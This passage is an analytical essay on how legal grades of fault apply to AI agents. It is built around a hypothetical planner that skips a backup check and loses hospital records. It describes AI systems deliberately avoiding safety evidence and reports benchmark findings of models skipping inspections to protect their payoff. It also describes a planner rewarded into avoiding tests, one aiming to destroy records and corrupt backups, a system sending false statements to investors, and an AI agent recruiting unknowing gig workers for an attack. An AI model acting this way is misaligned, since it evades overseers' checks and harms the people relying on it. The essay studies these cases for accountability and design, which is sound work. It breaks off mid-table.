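Courts usually justify the doctrine by claiming that willful blindness deserves the same blame as knowledge. Husak and Callender complain that judges assert this far more often than they defend it. One defence is that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. They reply that this shows the person who avoids it is to blame, but that dishonest people are not all equally bad. They suspect that many willfully ignorant defendants deserve less blame than knowing ones, because the people in a drug operation who can stay ignorant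 are mostly couriers, not organisers. This argument is weak, since a courier who looks inside the suitcase plays the same minor part as one who doesn't.

Kennedy, dissenting again in *Global-Tech*, compared a defence lawyer who knowingly helps a client to lie in court with one who avoids learning whether his client is lying. It isn't obvious that they are equally to blame, and Kennedy suggested that the answer might depend on why the second lawyer stayed ignorant.

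The legal philosopher Alex Sarch argues in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) that the broad claim of equal blame adopted by many courts covers too many people. He defends a narrower one, based on a duty to investigate reasonably. According to Webster's *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Sarch argues in a later book that, other things being equal, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one if his failure to inform himself was culpable enough. On this view the hospital administrator has little excuse, because she is responsible for every patient's records and the check takes ten minutes. She would have a better excuse if she could test the backup only by reading psychiatric notes she had no permission to open.

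Husak and Callender also argue that a statute requiring knowledge should not reach people who lack it, even if they are as blameworthy as people who have it. A gunman who misses may be as wicked as one who hits, but no court would convict him of murder, because the statute requires a death. The *Jewell* majority answered that "knowingly" already covered willful blindness when Congress used the word. But Charlow writes in *Wilful Ignorance and Criminal Culpability* (1992) that courts usually read the doctrine into statutes without trying to show that the legislature intended it. The objection is much weaker where a legislature has enacted the Code's rule on high probability.

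Refusing to look doesn't give anyone more information, even if the law counts it as knowledge. Husak and Callender imagine two people who each believe, on the same evidence, that a gem is a diamond. One of them has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't test the gem because he doesn't want to find out. He has no better evidence than the other person. For someone who has to approve a plan, the missing information matters more than blame. A reviewer might learn that a backup is out of date by asking a planner that knows it, but a willfully blind planner can report only a suspicion, so she will have to order the check herself.

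### A planner that skips the check

Now suppose that an AI planner plans the hospital's move. In its reasoning, it estimates an 80% chance that the backup is out of date. It notes that a test would take only ten minutes, but leaves the test out because a failure would have to be reported and would stop the move. If a planner can believe and avoid things in the sense the test in *Global-Tech* requires, this one meets both parts of it.

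Another planner might produce the same plan because it never considered the test, even if the gap in the log was in the text it read. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), coding agents that came across the solution to their task often did not use it. A language model judged these attempts, and on SWE-Bench, a set of software problems, it found that the agents' reasoning never mentioned the solution in more than 96 per cent of them, for both models studied. The agents had not rejected the solution as a trap or decided to do without it. A model can process something without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and overlooking a helpful answer is not the same as overlooking a danger. But a planner that can miss the answer to its own problem can presumably also miss a gap in a log, in which case it would be negligent at most.

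Training could also produce a planner that doesn't check. Suppose its developers rewarded it for each completed move and gave it nothing when a failed test stopped one. Over thousands of practice runs, it would get more reward by skipping tests, and it could learn to skip them without learning why that worked. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that some systems trained by reward, called model-free learners, may never explicitly predict the results of their actions. They learn which actions earn reward in which situations. Such a planner would skip the test from something like habit, without suspecting that the backup was bad.

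This planner is not willfully blind, because it doesn't believe there is probably a problem. But its ignorance isn't accidental, because the reward favoured plans that didn't uncover bad news. The fault may lie with the developers. If they thought it very likely that the reward was training the planner to avoid tests, and deliberately didn't examine its behaviour, they might be willfully blind themselves.

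### Changing only the duty to report

An experiment could help tell these planners apart. The experimenter offers a planner the ten-minute test and varies what it must do if the result is bad. In some runs the planner may go ahead whatever it finds, and in the others it must report a bad result and stop. The log, the deadline and the test itself stay the same.

A willfully blind planner should run the test less often when it would have to report the result than when it wouldn't. A planner that overlooks the test should skip it about equally often in both conditions, and a reminder that the test exists should make it run it more often in both. A planner that has learned to avoid all tests should also skip it in both conditions, but the reminder might make little difference.

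The comparison could still mislead if training had penalised only those tests that led to a stop. The planner might then have learned to skip a test whenever its instructions mention a duty to report, which would look just like willful blindness. The experimenter could also vary the log. If the planner is avoiding bad news, the duty to report should matter more when the log has a six-week gap than when it shows a successful backup last night, whereas a planner that has only learned to react to the mention of a duty should behave much the same with either log. Evidence of what the planner expected to find, such as its reasoning text, would also help.

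Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this kind of avoidance in people using variants of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes how participants used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair, which Dana, Weber and Kuang called "moral wiggle room". Tafveez wanted to know whether language models do something similar.

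### Models offered a safety report

In Tafveez's SAFE benchmark, a model decides whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. The model can inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150 and a cancelled launch earns nothing. When the model only had to ask for a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in about 96 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72, GPT-5.5 in 68 and o3, the oldest of the four, in 48.

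Skipping an inspection is sometimes sensible. If every undetected problem made the launch fail, inspecting would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10 per cent and 105 points when it was 70 per cent. An inspection that used up 60 points would therefore be worth skipping in the first case but not in the second. Yet raising the stated chance from 10 to 70 per cent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, although the models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value.

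In a further experiment on 50 scenarios, Tafveez varied the charge for inspecting separately from the duties that a finding would create. All four models always inspected when there was no charge and no duty. When any problem they found would have to be fixed and might delay or cancel the launch, o3's inspection rate fell to 40 per cent and Sonnet's to 90, while GPT-5.5 and Opus still always inspected. When the problem had to be fixed but there was no threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86 per cent of the time and Sonnet 96. A charge of 60 points with no duty attached had a much larger effect on most of the models, cutting inspection to 33 per cent for GPT-5.5, 18 for o3, 32 for Sonnet and 72 for Opus. Some of the scenarios were chosen because models had inspected less in them before, so the rates don't show how often models skip checks in general.

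Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting their payoff, not avoiding the burden of knowing. That counts against willful ignorance as Husak and Callender define it, because their definition requires a wish to escape blame. It is weaker evidence against willful ignorance under the Ninth Circuit's rule, which doesn't require that motive. A model that refuses a free report because the answer might cancel its launch may well be avoiding the truth deliberately. But it may not suspect a problem strongly enough, because the stated chance of one in SAFE was 10, 40 or 70 per cent, and only 70 per cent looks much like a high probability.

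The results for o3 come closest to willful blindness. Tafveez reran cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, this time without the duty to fix any problem. This changed the decision in 64 per cent of the o3 cases, compared with 8 per cent for Sonnet and none of 23 for GPT-5.5. Tafveez's classifier did not label any of the models' explanations for skipping as strategic ignorance. But the explanations are poor evidence, because changes in how the evidence was presented could alter a close decision without the model mentioning them.

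When inspecting was expensive, adding a duty to fix problems, with possible cancellation, had the opposite effect on two of the models, raising GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33 to 55 per cent and Opus's from 72 to 96. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may make inspection look like part of the procedure rather than an optional extra. If so, a rule that bad backups must be reported might make some planners more likely to test the backup, although the same rule gave the hospital administrator her reason not to test it.

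## Can a system that is not a legal person fall under these grades?

No court can convict the planner that lost the hospital's records, because software is neither a person nor a company. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on English law and new technology, starts from the same premise for private law but adds that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to AI.

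The grades can therefore describe a planner's behavior, but a court does not convict the planner under them. Legal fault belongs to its principals, meaning the developer, deployer or user on whose behalf it acts. A court judges each of them by their own state of mind, and it generally treats the state of mind of the people who run a company as the company's own.

An English case shows that describing a chatbot's conduct as encouraging a crime does not settle whether the chatbot is culpable. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it encouraged him. Police arrested him in 2021 with a crossbow. Krook writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and the judge did not decide whether the chatbot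 was culpable.

Making AI systems legal persons would not settle that question either, because it would not show what the hospital's planner had foreseen. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can question, prosecute and replace.

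### Harm with nobody to convict

The Law Commission illustrates the difficulty using the example of a company that lets an AI system write to its investors. The system learns that false statements win more business and sends them without any employee checking. English law makes it an offence to induce people into certain financial agreements by making false statements knowingly or recklessly. The company does not know about any particular false statement. It is reckless only if it is aware that the system might send false statements and unreasonably takes that risk, which is hard to prove if the risk seemed remote. Without that proof, nobody has committed the offence, even though the investors have lost money because of the false statements.

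The Law Commission calls such cases liability gaps, but it doesn't assume that Parliament should fill them. The law already leaves many harms unpunished when everyone involved took reasonable care. The paper proposes no reforms.

Krook is more worried. He imagines an AI agent that plans a terrorist attack and hires people through gig-work sites to carry out parts of it. One buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack and a third looks over the venue, and none of them knows what the others are doing. The English doctrine of innocent agency treats a human planner who uses unknowing helpers as having committed the crime himself, but if the planner is software, there is no such person to convict.

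According to *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, a Help Net Security article on the paper, Krook worked through twenty combinations of actor and scenario. Only one, in which a user deliberately gets round a model's safeguards to commit a crime, produces direct criminal liability under existing law. Ten produce liability only if the person had a particular state of mind, such as knowledge, recklessness or willful ignorance, so in half of the combinations liability depends on the grades of fault. Nine produce none. The tally does not show how often each combination will occur, so it does not give the likelihood of escaping punishment.

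The hospital case resembles one where a user sets a lawful goal and the agent pursues it by unlawful means, which is where Krook finds some of the largest gaps. Suppose the planner's purpose was to destroy the records, and it told a technician who didn't know the backup was bad to wipe the old server. If a human manager had given that instruction for the same purpose, the law could treat her as the one who destroyed the records. Because the instruction came from a planner, the prosecution would have to look for fault in the hospital or the vendor.

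### From the planner's grade to its principal's

A planner's grade of fault does not pass automatically to its principal. A hospital could be blameless even if its planner's goal was to delete the hospital's records, because the hospital might not have known about that goal. But the planner's grade may be evidence of what its principal knew or should have known.

Suppose a vendor supplied the planner that gambled on the backup. If the planner had taken the same gamble in eleven earlier moves, and the vendor's engineers had read about it in the logs, they knew that it takes such risks. Supplying it to a hospital without fixing this could be reckless. If the planner had instead overlooked the backup each time, its logs would contain no such warning. The vendor could then be negligent if a reasonable vendor would have tested for the oversight, and otherwise might not be at fault.

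Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), also look for recklessness in the decision to deploy a system. They argue that developers can no longer dismiss harmful behaviour as a fluke once experiments have shown that such systems adapt and keep pursuing their goals. A developer that refuses to run the tests may be willfully blind. They suggest keeping negligence for risks that nobody has yet documented. That goes too far, because recklessness requires that the particular defendant was aware of the risk, and a published experiment doesn't prove that a hospital manager read about it.

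The planner's written reasoning could also change the reviewer's grade of fault. If she reads that the planner estimates a one-in-twenty chance of a bad backup, she is aware of the risk, and approving the plan without a check may make her reckless. If she never opens the file, she is probably negligent at most, unless she left it closed because she suspected what was in it.

A court might even attribute the planner's estimate to the hospital. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites an American rule that a corporation has notice of whatever its records contain. If that rule extended to a planner's reasoning text, the hospital could have notice of a risk that no employee knew about. Hospitals would then have reason both to read the text and to avoid keeping it.

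### Is there a state of mind to grade?

All this assumes that words such as "gambled" and "overlooked" describe something true about the planner. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, deny that current AI programs have intentions as humans do. They fear that if liability depends on intention, a firm could escape it by giving the work to a program. They propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, liability would instead depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where a rule cannot work without an intention, the law would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

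Ayres and Balkin defend this by arguing that the law looks into people's minds mainly to protect their liberty, as the Supreme Court did for speakers in *Counterman*. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution, so they see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

This would work well for the hospital's patients. A careful planner would have checked the backup. If the hospital or the vendor failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that this one did, it would be liable for the loss, and no one would have to work out why the planner skipped the check.

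But the presumption of intention would treat alike planners that the hospital needs to tell apart. Losing records is a foreseeable result of skipping a backup check, so the planner that overlooked the backup would count as intending the loss, just like the planner that aimed for it. That may be acceptable when a court is deciding who should pay, but it doesn't help the hospital decide what to repair. The argument from liberty doesn't remove this problem, because a planner that aims to get rid of the records may try again by another route whether or not it has any liberty.

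Gervais and Nay think that Ayres and Balkin overestimate how often the law has relied on inner mental states. Jurors cannot observe a defendant's intention, so they infer it from what he did. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them. In an American contract case, a man claimed that he had signed away his farm as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. In their view, legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. They propose that courts ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal rule, and they offer five factors for deciding.

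| Factor | When it supports treating conduct as intentional | The hospital's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means | It chose the steps of the move |
| Goal persistence | The system adapts to obstacles and keeps its objective | It kept to the Monday deadline |
| Inducement of reliance | The design leads people to trust the system | Perhaps, if the vendor presented it as an expert |
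| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did | This depends on what records of its working survive |
| Deployment context | The stakes are high or the users are vulnerable | It was working in healthcare |

The factors give much the same result for the planner that overlooked the backup, the one that took a chance on it and the one that aimed for the loss. Reliance and context concern the people affected and the stakes, which were the same in all three cases. Opacity is an especially poor guide to the grade, because the less anyone can learn about why the check was missing, the stronger the case for calling the omission intentional. That rule makes sense in court, because a vendor should not benefit from its system being impossible to explain, but it cannot help anyone find out which planner the hospital had.

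Persistence comes closest to a mental element, and Gervais and Nay tested it. They had an AI agent build a small web server and repeatedly sabotaged the work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. The coding agent Claude Code ran the experiment and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance, so someone else needs to check the results. Even if the results are right, they concern only persistence toward an assigned goal. All three of the hospital's planners might persist in finishing the move by Monday. Only the planner that aimed to eliminate the records would have a reason to persist in eliminating them, for instance by deleting a new backup that a technician had made.

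Gervais and Nay oppose attributing a guilty mind to the AI system itself, because punishment presupposes someone who can deserve it, and they don't offer the factors as a way to grade a machine's guilt. They also say that the same conduct could count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

O'Keefe and colleagues are more willing to grade the system. They argue that many mental states that matter in law are functional, meaning they are defined by what they do and not by how they feel. An intention, on this view, is largely a plan or disposition to take actions that further some end and avoid actions that frustrate it. A planner could have that without being conscious. Ashton tries to make such ideas exact with formal definitions of intent for algorithms.

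This view does distinguish between the hospital's planners. The one that had the loss as its goal is disposed to counter anything that would prevent the loss, and the others are not. An estimate of the risk affects the choice of the planner that gambled, but not the choice of the planner that overlooked the backup.

It is difficult to choose a rule that a court could use to decide what an AI system knows. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that a system "knows" any information that someone feeds into it while it is working. Under this rule, if the planner read text that included the backup log, it knew about the six-week gap even if the gap had no effect on its plan. Nobody would say that a human clerk knew about the gap after merely scrolling past the same line. The rule is simple, but it would count many oversights as knowledge, so negligence would almost disappear as a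 separate grade.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest using the system's written reasoning as evidence. If a planner writes that there is a one in twenty chance the backup is bad, then skips the check to save time, that is good evidence of recklessness. Reasoning that never mentions the risk is much weaker evidence of innocence, and they warn against relying on it because the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. In hard cases they would let a court weigh the reasoning alongside the system's instructions, training and past behaviour, much as some scholars would have courts infer a company's intentions.

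### Deterring a planner that nobody can blame

Some harm will remain that no human intended or foresaw. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases where an AI system does something that would be criminal if a person did it, and no identifiable human can fairly be held responsible. According to a survey of the debate by Samiul Huq, Abbott and Sarch accept that the law could in theory punish the system, but they think the drawbacks would be too great, because doing so would require large changes to criminal law and might gradually lead to legal rights for machines. They would rather have the law designate a Responsible Person for the system, who would commit an offence by breaching certain duties negligently or recklessly.

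In the hospital, that might be the head of IT, who would have a legal duty to make sure someone tests a backup before anyone wipes a server. A court could then grade her conduct and ignore the planner's. This would close much of the gap, and it would be practical because a jury knows how to judge a head of IT. She would still need to know what had gone wrong with the planner to stop it happening again.

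In a 2024 article that Huq also describes, Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider whether the law could deter an AI system that can't be held to blame. They distinguish a *machina economicissima*, which weighs legal penalties against what it stands to gain, from a *machina legalis*, which rules out any option that would break the law. For the first, they propose penalties large enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law.

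The gambling planner is close to a *machina economicissima*. Suppose finishing by Monday is worth 100 points to it, and it assumes that a bad backup would mean losing the records. If the chance of a bad backup is one in twenty, a 1,000-point penalty for losing the records lowers its expected score by only 50 points, so it still skips the check. The penalty must exceed 2,000 points before the planner would run the check, or 4,000 if it expects to be caught only half the time.

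The same penalty would have no immediate effect on the planner that overlooked the backup, because its calculation never included the possibility of losing the records. For the planner whose goal was to get rid of the records, the penalty would have to outweigh whatever it gained from the loss, and its principals might not know how much that was. Anyone setting the penalty therefore needs a good idea of the planner's grade. A penalty that applied only to risks the planner had written down could make matters worse, because a planner trained under it might learn to stop writing them down.

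A firm prohibition avoids some of this. A rule against wiping any server before its backup has passed a test would have stopped all three plans, provided the planner followed it. But Huq notes that deterring one unlawful strategy doesn't prevent a system from finding another, and someone has to translate legal prohibitions into rules that the system can apply to situations nobody foresaw. The planner whose goal was to delete the records might let the backup pass its test and then corrupt it.

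O'Keefe and colleagues propose that, at least where the stakes are high, the law should require AI agents to be built so that they refuse to act illegally, even for their principals. Such an agent would be a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. They compare it to a knife that could perceive an intended murder and retract its blade. If such a knife existed, the law could reasonably require it to retract.

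Most criminal prohibitions include a mental element, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent may often be able to comply just by avoiding the prohibited act, whether or not it has mental states. For example, an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property will comply with a law against doing so knowingly. They suggest the law could also create offences for AI agents that apply when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

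This works better for false statements than for the hospital's records. No planner can be certain of obeying a rule against losing records, because any move carries some risk. The alternative offence would probably miss both the gambling planner and the planner that wanted the loss, since a reasonable person would not expect a loss that had only a one in twenty chance of happening. The gambling planner did wrong by taking a risk that the deadline did not justify. To obey a rule against that, a planner must notice risks and weigh them against the reasons for taking them, so the mental element, or something with the same function, returns as a design requirement.

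### Recklessness without awareness

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card calls some of the model's actions reckless. A footnote explains that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning or its assessment of the risk.

That is a cautious way to write about a machine, and it matches one ordinary use of "reckless". People call a driver reckless after watching him overtake on a blind bend, without wondering what he was thinking. But under the Model Penal Code, recklessness also requires conscious disregard of the risk. The footnote omits that requirement, so its definition covers any dangerous act that a careful actor would have avoided.

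Someone who did such an act might be negligent, reckless or worse. English law used "reckless" almost as broadly under the *Caldwell* rule, which the Lords abandoned because people who had not seen the danger were convicted under it. A machine faces no conviction, so the broad usage is not unjust to it. But the hospital could then call its planner reckless whether the planner had overlooked the backup or gambled on it, and an engineer told only that the planner was reckless would not know which fault to repair.

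## How can each grade be defined from a planner's predictions and choices?

To know which fault to repair, an engineer needs definitions that depend on what the planner predicted and what it was trying to achieve. Computer scientists have proposed several, which together cover most of the grades, though none covers them all. The numerical example below shows where each definition applies. Its figures for the hospital are all invented, and they replace the one-in-twenty chance used so far.

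### Is the risk worth taking?

Suppose the move has a 0.2% chance of losing the records if the planner includes a backup check, and an 8% chance if it doesn't. A loss would cost the hospital $2,000,000. The check would cost $12,000, mostly because it would make the move run past Monday morning.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for such choices in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A person who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The check lowers the probability of a loss from 0.08 to 0.002, so P here is the difference, 0.078. On average the check saves 0.078 × $2,000,000 = $156,000, which is thirteen times its cost, so skipping it is an unjustified risk.

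Hand's formula comes from civil law, and the Model Penal Code's "gross deviation" is harder to prove. If the check cost $150,000, skipping it would still fail Hand's test, but few people would call that a gross deviation. The case is much stronger when the expected loss is thirteen times the cost of the check, although the Code sets no ratio. No single probability could mark the point where recklessness begins either, because, as Ashton points out, a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone is more serious than a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window.

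Ashton also notes that a small risk grows when a machine repeats it. If a vendor's planner skipped the check in sixty independent moves, the chance of at least one loss would be about 99 per cent. The vendor could be practically certain that some hospital would lose its records, while putting the chance for any particular hospital at only 8 per cent. It is unclear whether the vendor would be acting knowingly. A firm that builds enough bridges may be just as certain that a worker will die, but most people would not say that it kills knowingly.

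### Changing only the estimate and the aim

Now keep the plan and the real risk the same, and vary only what the planner estimates and what it wants.

| Planner's estimate of the chance of loss | If the plan could not cause the loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, where a competent planner would estimate 0.08 | It would keep the plan | Negligence |
| 0.08 | It would keep the plan | Recklessness |
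| About 0.99 | It would keep the plan | Knowledge |
| 0.08 | It would drop the plan | Purpose |

The negligent planner's choice makes sense given its estimate. If the chance of loss were only 0.001, the check would save at most $2,000 on average, so paying $12,000 for it would be wasteful. The fault is in the estimate. If a competent planner would also have estimated 0.001, perhaps because the log showed a successful test the day before, this planner would not be at fault.

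The reckless planner estimates the chance of loss correctly but wrongly skips the check. The check is worth its $12,000 cost if it lowers the chance of a $2,000,000 loss by more than 0.006 ($12,000 ÷ $2,000,000), and the planner predicts that it would lower that chance by 0.078.

An engineer should class the planner as knowing, even though the real chance of the loss is 0.08, because a planner that accepts what it takes to be a near-certain loss would accept a real one too. A lawyer might object that nobody can be aware of a certainty that doesn't exist, but the law does something similar for attempted crimes. The English statute on attempts, which Ashton quotes, judges a defendant's intention on the facts as he believed them to be.

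The purposeful planner has the same estimate as the reckless one, so only its aim separates them.

### Ashton's three kinds of intent

Ashton's definitions follow the law most closely. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The foreseen chance may be tiny, so a planner that wants the records gone intends their loss even if it predicts a probability of only 0.08. The agent also directly intends any intermediate result it must bring about to reach its goal. Direct intent corresponds to the grade of purpose in the Code.

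The difficult condition is the aim. In Ashton's preprint, an agent could satisfy it either by desiring the result or by choosing an action while foreseeing that some alternative was less likely to cause the result. Ashton argued that courts already accept the second route. If a sane man points a gun he knows is loaded at someone's head and fires, a court will not take seriously his claim that he did not aim to do harm.

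That works for the gunman, but it would eliminate recklessness as a separate grade, because a reckless planner always knows of a safer alternative. The planner that estimated 0.08 foresaw that running the check would make a loss less likely, so it would count as directly intending the loss. A later version of the definition replaces this route with a counterfactual one, under which an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen a different action had its chosen action been unable to produce that result. The middle column of the table uses this test, and under it the reckless planner does not count as aiming at the loss.

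To obliquely intend a side effect X, an agent must directly intend some result Y and be almost certain that its action, or its action together with Y, will also cause X. The second possibility, which follows the Law Commission's 1993 proposal, makes this definition wider than the Code's definition of knowledge. Suppose a planner thinks it has only an even chance of wiping the old server before the lease ends, but is sure that a successful wipe will destroy the only good copy of the records. It puts the chance of loss at 0.5, far below practical certainty, so it is reckless under the Code, but under Ashton's definition it obliquely intends the loss.

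An agent has ulterior intent now if it is committed to a later action should a certain situation arise, and if it would intend the result, directly or obliquely, when it acted. Suppose the planner's instructions include deleting any spare copy that a technician makes, because a spare copy would preserve the records. It intends that deletion on Friday, even if it thinks a spare copy unlikely. Commitment is hard to prove in people, but Ashton observes that it may be easier to prove in an algorithm deployed with a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). The conditional steps of a plan are therefore worth a reviewer's close reading.

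Ashton does not give formal definitions of recklessness or negligence. Both need an outside standard of acceptable risk, and negligence also needs a standard for what the planner should have known. It isn't obvious whether that standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. People can judge what other people ought to notice because they have had similar experiences, but Ashton doubts that they can judge this for machines without expert help.

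### A degree of blame

A measure that can cover negligence comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They begin with how much more likely an action a makes a bad outcome than an alternative a′ would have:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

If a is skipping the check and a′ is running it, δ = 0.08 − 0.002 = 0.078. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have been costly. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying himself made a large difference to whether the stranger lived, but we hardly blame him. The degree of blameworthiness is

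δ × (N − C) / N

where C is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if the alternative is no dearer. N is a number that sets how much cost excuses, and it must be larger than the cost of any available action. An action's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives. With N at $100,000, the $12,000 check gives 0.078 × 0.88, or about 0.069. With N at $20,000, so that cost excuses much more, it gives about 0.031.

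An agent can be judged by the probabilities it should have had instead of its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge this way a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe for his patient because he was too lazy to read the warning. The choice of probabilities also separates negligence from recklessness. The negligent planner, which put the chance of loss at 0.001, has almost no blame by its own estimates but 0.078 by a competent planner's, before any reduction for cost. The reckless planner has 0.078 by both.

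Unlike Hand's formula, this one doesn't include the size of the loss. Skipping the check would be equally blameworthy if the server held canteen menus, unless whoever applies the formula chose a smaller N for trivial losses. The formula also leaves out aims, so the reckless planner and the purposeful one get the same score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately.

### The reasons for a choice

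Under both their definition of intention and a later one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, so that getting the outcome some other way would remove that reason. In the 2024 paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

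Ward and colleagues write the condition as a comparison of expected utility, which is the average value to the agent of everything that might happen:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as π would have made it)

π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, and Y is a set of outcomes. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if Y were made to turn out as it would under π. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent chose π in order to get Y. Y must be as small as possible, to exclude irrelevant side effects.

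Suppose a gambling planner scores 10 points for finishing by Monday and loses 100 if the hospital loses its records. Skipping the check scores 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 2 points on average, while running it misses Monday and scores −0.2. If the plan with the check also finished by Monday, it would score 9.8, which is more than 2, so the planner intends to finish by Monday. If that plan instead missed Monday and lost the records as often as skipping does, it would score −8, still below 2, so the planner does not intend the loss. Now suppose another planner scores 100 points for the loss and nothing for the deadline. Making the loss as likely with the check as without it raises the score for running the check from 0.2 to 8, the same as for skipping it, so this planner intends the loss.

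The calculation also shows where the gambler is at fault. The gambler treats losing the records as only ten times as bad as finishing late, but by the hospital's figures, losing them is about 167 times as bad as paying for the check.

The minimal set of outcomes is useful when a planner has more than one motive, which matters to a reviewer if one of them is bad. Suppose the loss is certain, and the planner scores 50 points for finishing by Monday, 50 for the loss, and −10 for the effort of the move. It would go ahead even if the plan could not cause the loss, because finishing alone would still leave it with 40 points. The counterfactual test in the table would therefore fail to classify the loss as purposeful. Both formal definitions count both outcomes as intended, because the planner would stop preferring the plan only if it could get both without the move.

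The two definitions differ on whether an agent can intend an outcome it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the best outcome the agent thinks possible as intended, even without such influence. Ward and colleagues require influence, so under their definition, if a flood would have destroyed both servers whatever the planner did, the planner did not intentionally cause the loss, even if it preferred that outcome.

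Neither definition includes knowledge. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) shows that, under two accounts of this kind, the insurance bomber does not intend to kill the people on board, and adds oblique intent to both. Without that addition, a planner that acted to avoid a late fee, while 99 per cent sure that it would destroy every patient's records, would have intended only to avoid the fee. That describes the planner's reasons accurately, but it would be a poor guide to how dangerous the planner is.

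Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone, without referring to the agent's goals. An observer holds an outcome fixed and sees whether the agent changes what it does. Other researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent makes the best choice whenever an outcome is held fixed in this way, and switches only when it gains by switching. They say it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

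### Measuring how close a policy comes to causing harm

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a different approach. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a set of states together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. From this they calculate the lowest and highest probability of the harm that any reasonable policy could produce, and see where the agent's own policy falls between them. Their intention quotient is

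ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

where P is the probability of harm under the agent's policy. A quotient near 1 means the agent acted almost as it would have done if it were trying to cause the harm. The gap Pmax − Pmin is the agent's scope of agency. If it is small, the agent could hardly have affected the outcome, and the quotient is weak evidence.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was 0.18, below the 0.5 they required, so they varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged about 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.5, which they counted as evidence of intentional behaviour. A second driving agent's quotient settled at about 0.53, too close to the middle for them to judge its intent even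 after 100 scenarios. A third agent's quotient was 0.14, which they counted as evidence that it did not intend to hit anyone.

In the hospital case, the result depends heavily on which policies count as reasonable. If the planner could have destroyed the records outright, Pmax is 1 and skipping the check gives a quotient of 0.078 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.08, which looks like strong evidence against intention. If the planner could only run the check or skip it, the quotient is 1, but the scope of agency is 0.078, so the method is inconclusive.

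The following table applies the definitions to the four planners. It leaves out the reduction for cost and assumes that the planner could have destroyed the records outright.

| Planner | Blame by its own estimates | Blame by competent estimates | Ashton | Ward and colleagues | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
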